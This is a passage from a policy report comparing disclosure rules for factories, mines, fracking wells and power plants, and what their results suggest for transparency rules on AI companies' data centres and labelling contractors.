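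Good supplier lists from clothing brands are much more specific than the lists OpenAI and Anthropic publish. Brands that sign the industry's Transparency Pledge give each factory's address, parent company, product type and approximate number of workers, according to ICAR, a coalition that campaigns on corporate accountability. An equivalent list for data centres would give each site's street address, owner, purpose and power capacity. The pledge does not cover working conditions or suppliers further down the chain, so an AI company that fully met the same standard could name GlobalLogic and leave out its staffing agencies.

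### Whether naming a factory improves it

There is better evidence for publishing what inspectors find inside factories. Better Work, a programme of the International Labour Organization and the World Bank's IFC, inspects clothing factories and publishes some of the results under the factories' names. Better Work's *Public Disclosure of Supplier Labor Standards* (2025) summarises a study of 5,330 inspections between 2015 and 2020, which found that factories complied better with the standards whose results were public and also with others that stayed private. In China, by contrast, companies improved the reported measure and neglected another. One possible reason for the difference is that Better Work's inspectors also checked the unpublished standards.

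Other studies of the programme suggest that publication is only part of the explanation. *Public Disclosure, Reputation Sensitivity, and Labor Law Compliance*, by Ang, Brown and colleagues, found that Cambodian factories improved more slowly after the programme stopped publishing their results, but did not fall back to their original level of compliance. *Public Disclosure in Vietnam* found that staying in the programme did the most to improve compliance. Factories that join and stay in an inspection programme may be more willing to improve than those that leave, so these results may not hold for a contractor that wants to avoid inspection.

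The buyer's response can matter more than the audience's. Amengual and Distelhorst (2020) studied a company that graded its supplier factories on labour standards. A failing grade led to improvement only when the company's purchasing department threatened to stop buying, in which case it reduced the chance of failing again by 22 percentage points. Long-standing suppliers improved most.

This applies well to data labelling, because Google or Meta can be a large enough customer to influence a contractor. But the threat has to give the contractor time to improve, and Meta's abrupt exit from Sama did not.

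California has a lighter rule, which since 2012 has required large retailers and manufacturers that do business in the state to publish what they do to keep slavery and trafficking out of their supply chains. A company can comply by stating that it does nothing. Guoman She found in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Nonfinancial Disclosure* (2022) that companies under the law checked their suppliers more than companies outside it, and that their suppliers' human-rights records improved. The main doubt is about measurement, because a supplier's record omits abuses that nobody discovers. The law probably would not cover a developer that only sells access to a model, because it is neither a retailer nor a manufacturer.

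### What the successful rules had in common

The table compares the rules by four features that might explain their results.

| Rule or scheme | Detail of the data | Who could act | Check on the data | Cost of a bad result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine safety, US (Christensen and colleagues) | Each mine | Investors, regulators | Government inspections | Fines, closures, lower share price | 13% fewer injuries |
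| Drinking water, US (Baker and colleagues) | Each water system | Regulators; customers only weakly | Legal testing rules, with gaps | Breach of a legal standard | About a third fewer health violations |
| Fracking, US states (Bonetti and colleagues) | Each well | Local press, campaigners, regulators | Independent river measurements | Protest, threat of bans | Salts down 9% to 14% |
| Greenhouse gases, US (Tomar; Yang and colleagues) | Each large plant | Other plants, legislators | Self-certified, electronic checks | Fear of future laws | Down 7.9% at reporting plants; no fall across power companies |
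| Greenhouse gases, UK (Downar and colleagues) | Company totals, with site data elsewhere | Investors, customers | Verified carbon-market data | Reputation | Down about 8% in Europe |
| Conflict minerals, US | Each company's sourcing | Buyers, by leaving | Hard to trace to a mine | Reputation | More infant deaths and violence |

Disclosure seems to help most when it gives comparable figures for each site. In Britain, the law required only company totals, but readers and researchers could still consult the site data behind them. Conflict-minerals reports gave buyers no easy way to tell a safe Congolese mine from a dangerous one, so buyers avoided both.

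It is less clear that disclosure needs a powerful audience to work. Fracking companies faced newspapers and protesters, but water utilities improved with little sign of pressure from their customers. The utilities did have legal limits to meet, which gave managers a clear target. Where no such limit exists, as with a data centre's water use, someone else has to press for one.

Independent checks make the results more believable and cheating harder. The river measurements are convincing because no fracking company supplied them. Equivalent checks on AI companies would be air monitors outside a site's fence, the water utility's meter readings and, for safety claims, evaluators who can see the original evidence.

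A lower share price, a lost customer or the prospect of a stricter law can be enough of a penalty, even without a fine. But the rule also needs to cover the places where a company could move the harm, which the American emissions programme did not do. It must also make improving a site more attractive than abandoning it, and the conflict-minerals rule failed to do that.

### Few companies, worldwide sales and rented buildings

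There are so few AI companies that the average effects above are a poor forecast for any one of them. If a rule reduces emissions by 8% across hundreds of companies, some of those companies may not have changed, and one AI developer that ignores the rule could cause much of the industry's harm. Comparison between peers may also be less effective in AI. There are hundreds of large data centres, enough to compare cooling systems or water use, but if most new sites burn gas, a manager who compares their site with competitors' will see little reason to stop burning it.

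But a small industry is easier to watch. Readers had to learn the names of thousands of fracking wells and their operators, whereas most people interested in AI can already name OpenAI and Google. One newspaper or campaign group could follow every frontier developer if it could connect each developer to its sites.

When a company sells worldwide, pressure from customers is weaker, since someone using Claude in Germany is unlikely to read about a turbine in Mississippi. But regulators have more power, because a government can set conditions for selling in its market wherever the company is based, as Europe did with the rules behind the sub-processor lists. Such a rule needs to cover foreign sites, or companies can comply by moving their worst sites abroad.

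Because AI developers rent so much of their data-centre space, a rule modelled on mine ownership or plant emissions would often name the landlord rather than the developer. A better rule would require both the owner and the main user to report each site, using a shared site number so that nobody counts its emissions twice. The mining study suggests that linking sites to companies can change conduct even when all the underlying facts are already public.

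Enforcement may be the weakest point. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) examines laws that make developers disclose their training data, including California's AB 2013. It argues that a developer may rationally break such a law, because admitting what it used could expose it to much larger copyright or privacy claims. The same reasoning applies to data centres. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,400 for each day that xAI ran turbines without permits, which over a year would come to

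124,400 × 365 ≈ $45.4 million.

If a disclosure law had the same maximum fine as SB 53, $1 million per violation, a company with unpermitted turbines could save money by paying a fine instead of disclosing them.
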